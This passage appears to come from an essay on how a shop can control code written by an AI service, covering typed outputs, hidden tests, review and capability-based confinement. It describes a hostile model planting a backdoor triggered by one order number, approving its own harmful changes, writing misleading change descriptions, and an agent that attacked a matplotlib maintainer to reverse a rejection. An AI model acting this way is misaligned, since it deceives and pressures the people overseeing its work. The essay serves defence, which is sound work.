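The shop can require typed outputs, run independent tests, review code before using it, and grant deployment rights separately. Typed outputs and separate deployment rights restrict access, and ordinary software can enforce them without assessing whether the code is good. Tests and review reintroduce the need to judge the code itself.

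**Typed outputs.** A typed output has a fixed form that software can check, like the number of lamps. Many changes to a website need only new values, such as a price or the shop's opening hours. The service can enter these in a form with fixed fields and ranges, and software written by people can then update the site. But repairing a fault in the search function requires code. The shop can still reject any change that touches the build scripts, adds an outside library or changes files outside the search folder. These rules limit which files the service can change, but the code in those files can still do anything the server allows.

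**Independent tests.** The shop should keep its most important tests where the service can neither read nor change them, and run all tests on a build server without network access or keys. Both measures restrict access, but accepting code because it passed is a judgement about its content, based on a sample of its behaviour. Sun and colleagues point out that a failed security test proves that a flaw exists, but tests cannot try every malicious input. If a hostile model wrote code that misbehaves for just one value of a 64-bit order number, a million random tests would have about a one in 18 trillion chance of finding it.

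Tests work better against ordinary mistakes, because the same well-known attacks succeed against many programs. But the tests have to be good. Wu and colleagues found that many of the security tests they had planned to reuse checked the text of the code instead of running it, so a program could sometimes pass by including the right comment. They had experts rewrite the tests to attack the running program.

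The shop can require a person or another model to approve each change before anyone merges it. Software can enforce this requirement, but the reviewer still has to judge the code. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own insecure code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Review by the same model is therefore worthwhile, but it would miss about three flaws in ten. A hostile model could also hide harmful changes more carefully, or approve them as the reviewer.

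A different model reviewing the code might catch more flaws. Wu and colleagues conclude that it would. In their tests, at least one of the six agents wrote secure, working code for 44% of tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best single agent. But they didn't test how well the models review code.

Human reviewers have their own weaknesses. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a study by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Reviewers can also be pressured. Anthropic recounts that after a maintainer of the programming library matplotlib rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The shop's service could not publish anything, but it could write a misleading description of its change for the reviewer. Screening can also fail for output other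 than programs. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign the model trained on it.

The service should have no right to put code on the live site, and the shop should give the code its own narrow set of rights when it runs. In Miller's model, code is only data until a loader, the part of a system that starts new programs, turns it into a running program. "Data provides only information, not access", so the text in the branch brings no rights. The new program receives only the references that whoever uses the loader chooses to give it.

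The shop could give the search function a read-only reference to the product list and nothing else. If the service hid code in the function to copy orders to an outside address, that code could not access the orders or the network. With this restriction, the auditor can exclude the customer records from *B* without reading the code.

This protection requires a loader that adds no rights of its own. Miller gives Java as a counterexample, because some names in a Java program give it access to powerful system functions even if the person loading it never supplied them. An ordinary web server has a similar weakness when all its code runs under one account. The shop would have to move the search function into its own sandbox, which takes work and may slow the site.

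The checkout function is harder to confine because it needs customers' addresses and the right to charge their cards. A monitor at the payment connection could compare each charge with the price list and keep a running total. The monitor would not stop faulty code from showing one customer another's address, since the function has to read and display addresses. To prevent that, the shop could put the address lookup behind a small program that returns only the logged-in customer's address. People would have to write and check that program themselves, and keep it out of the branch the service can change.
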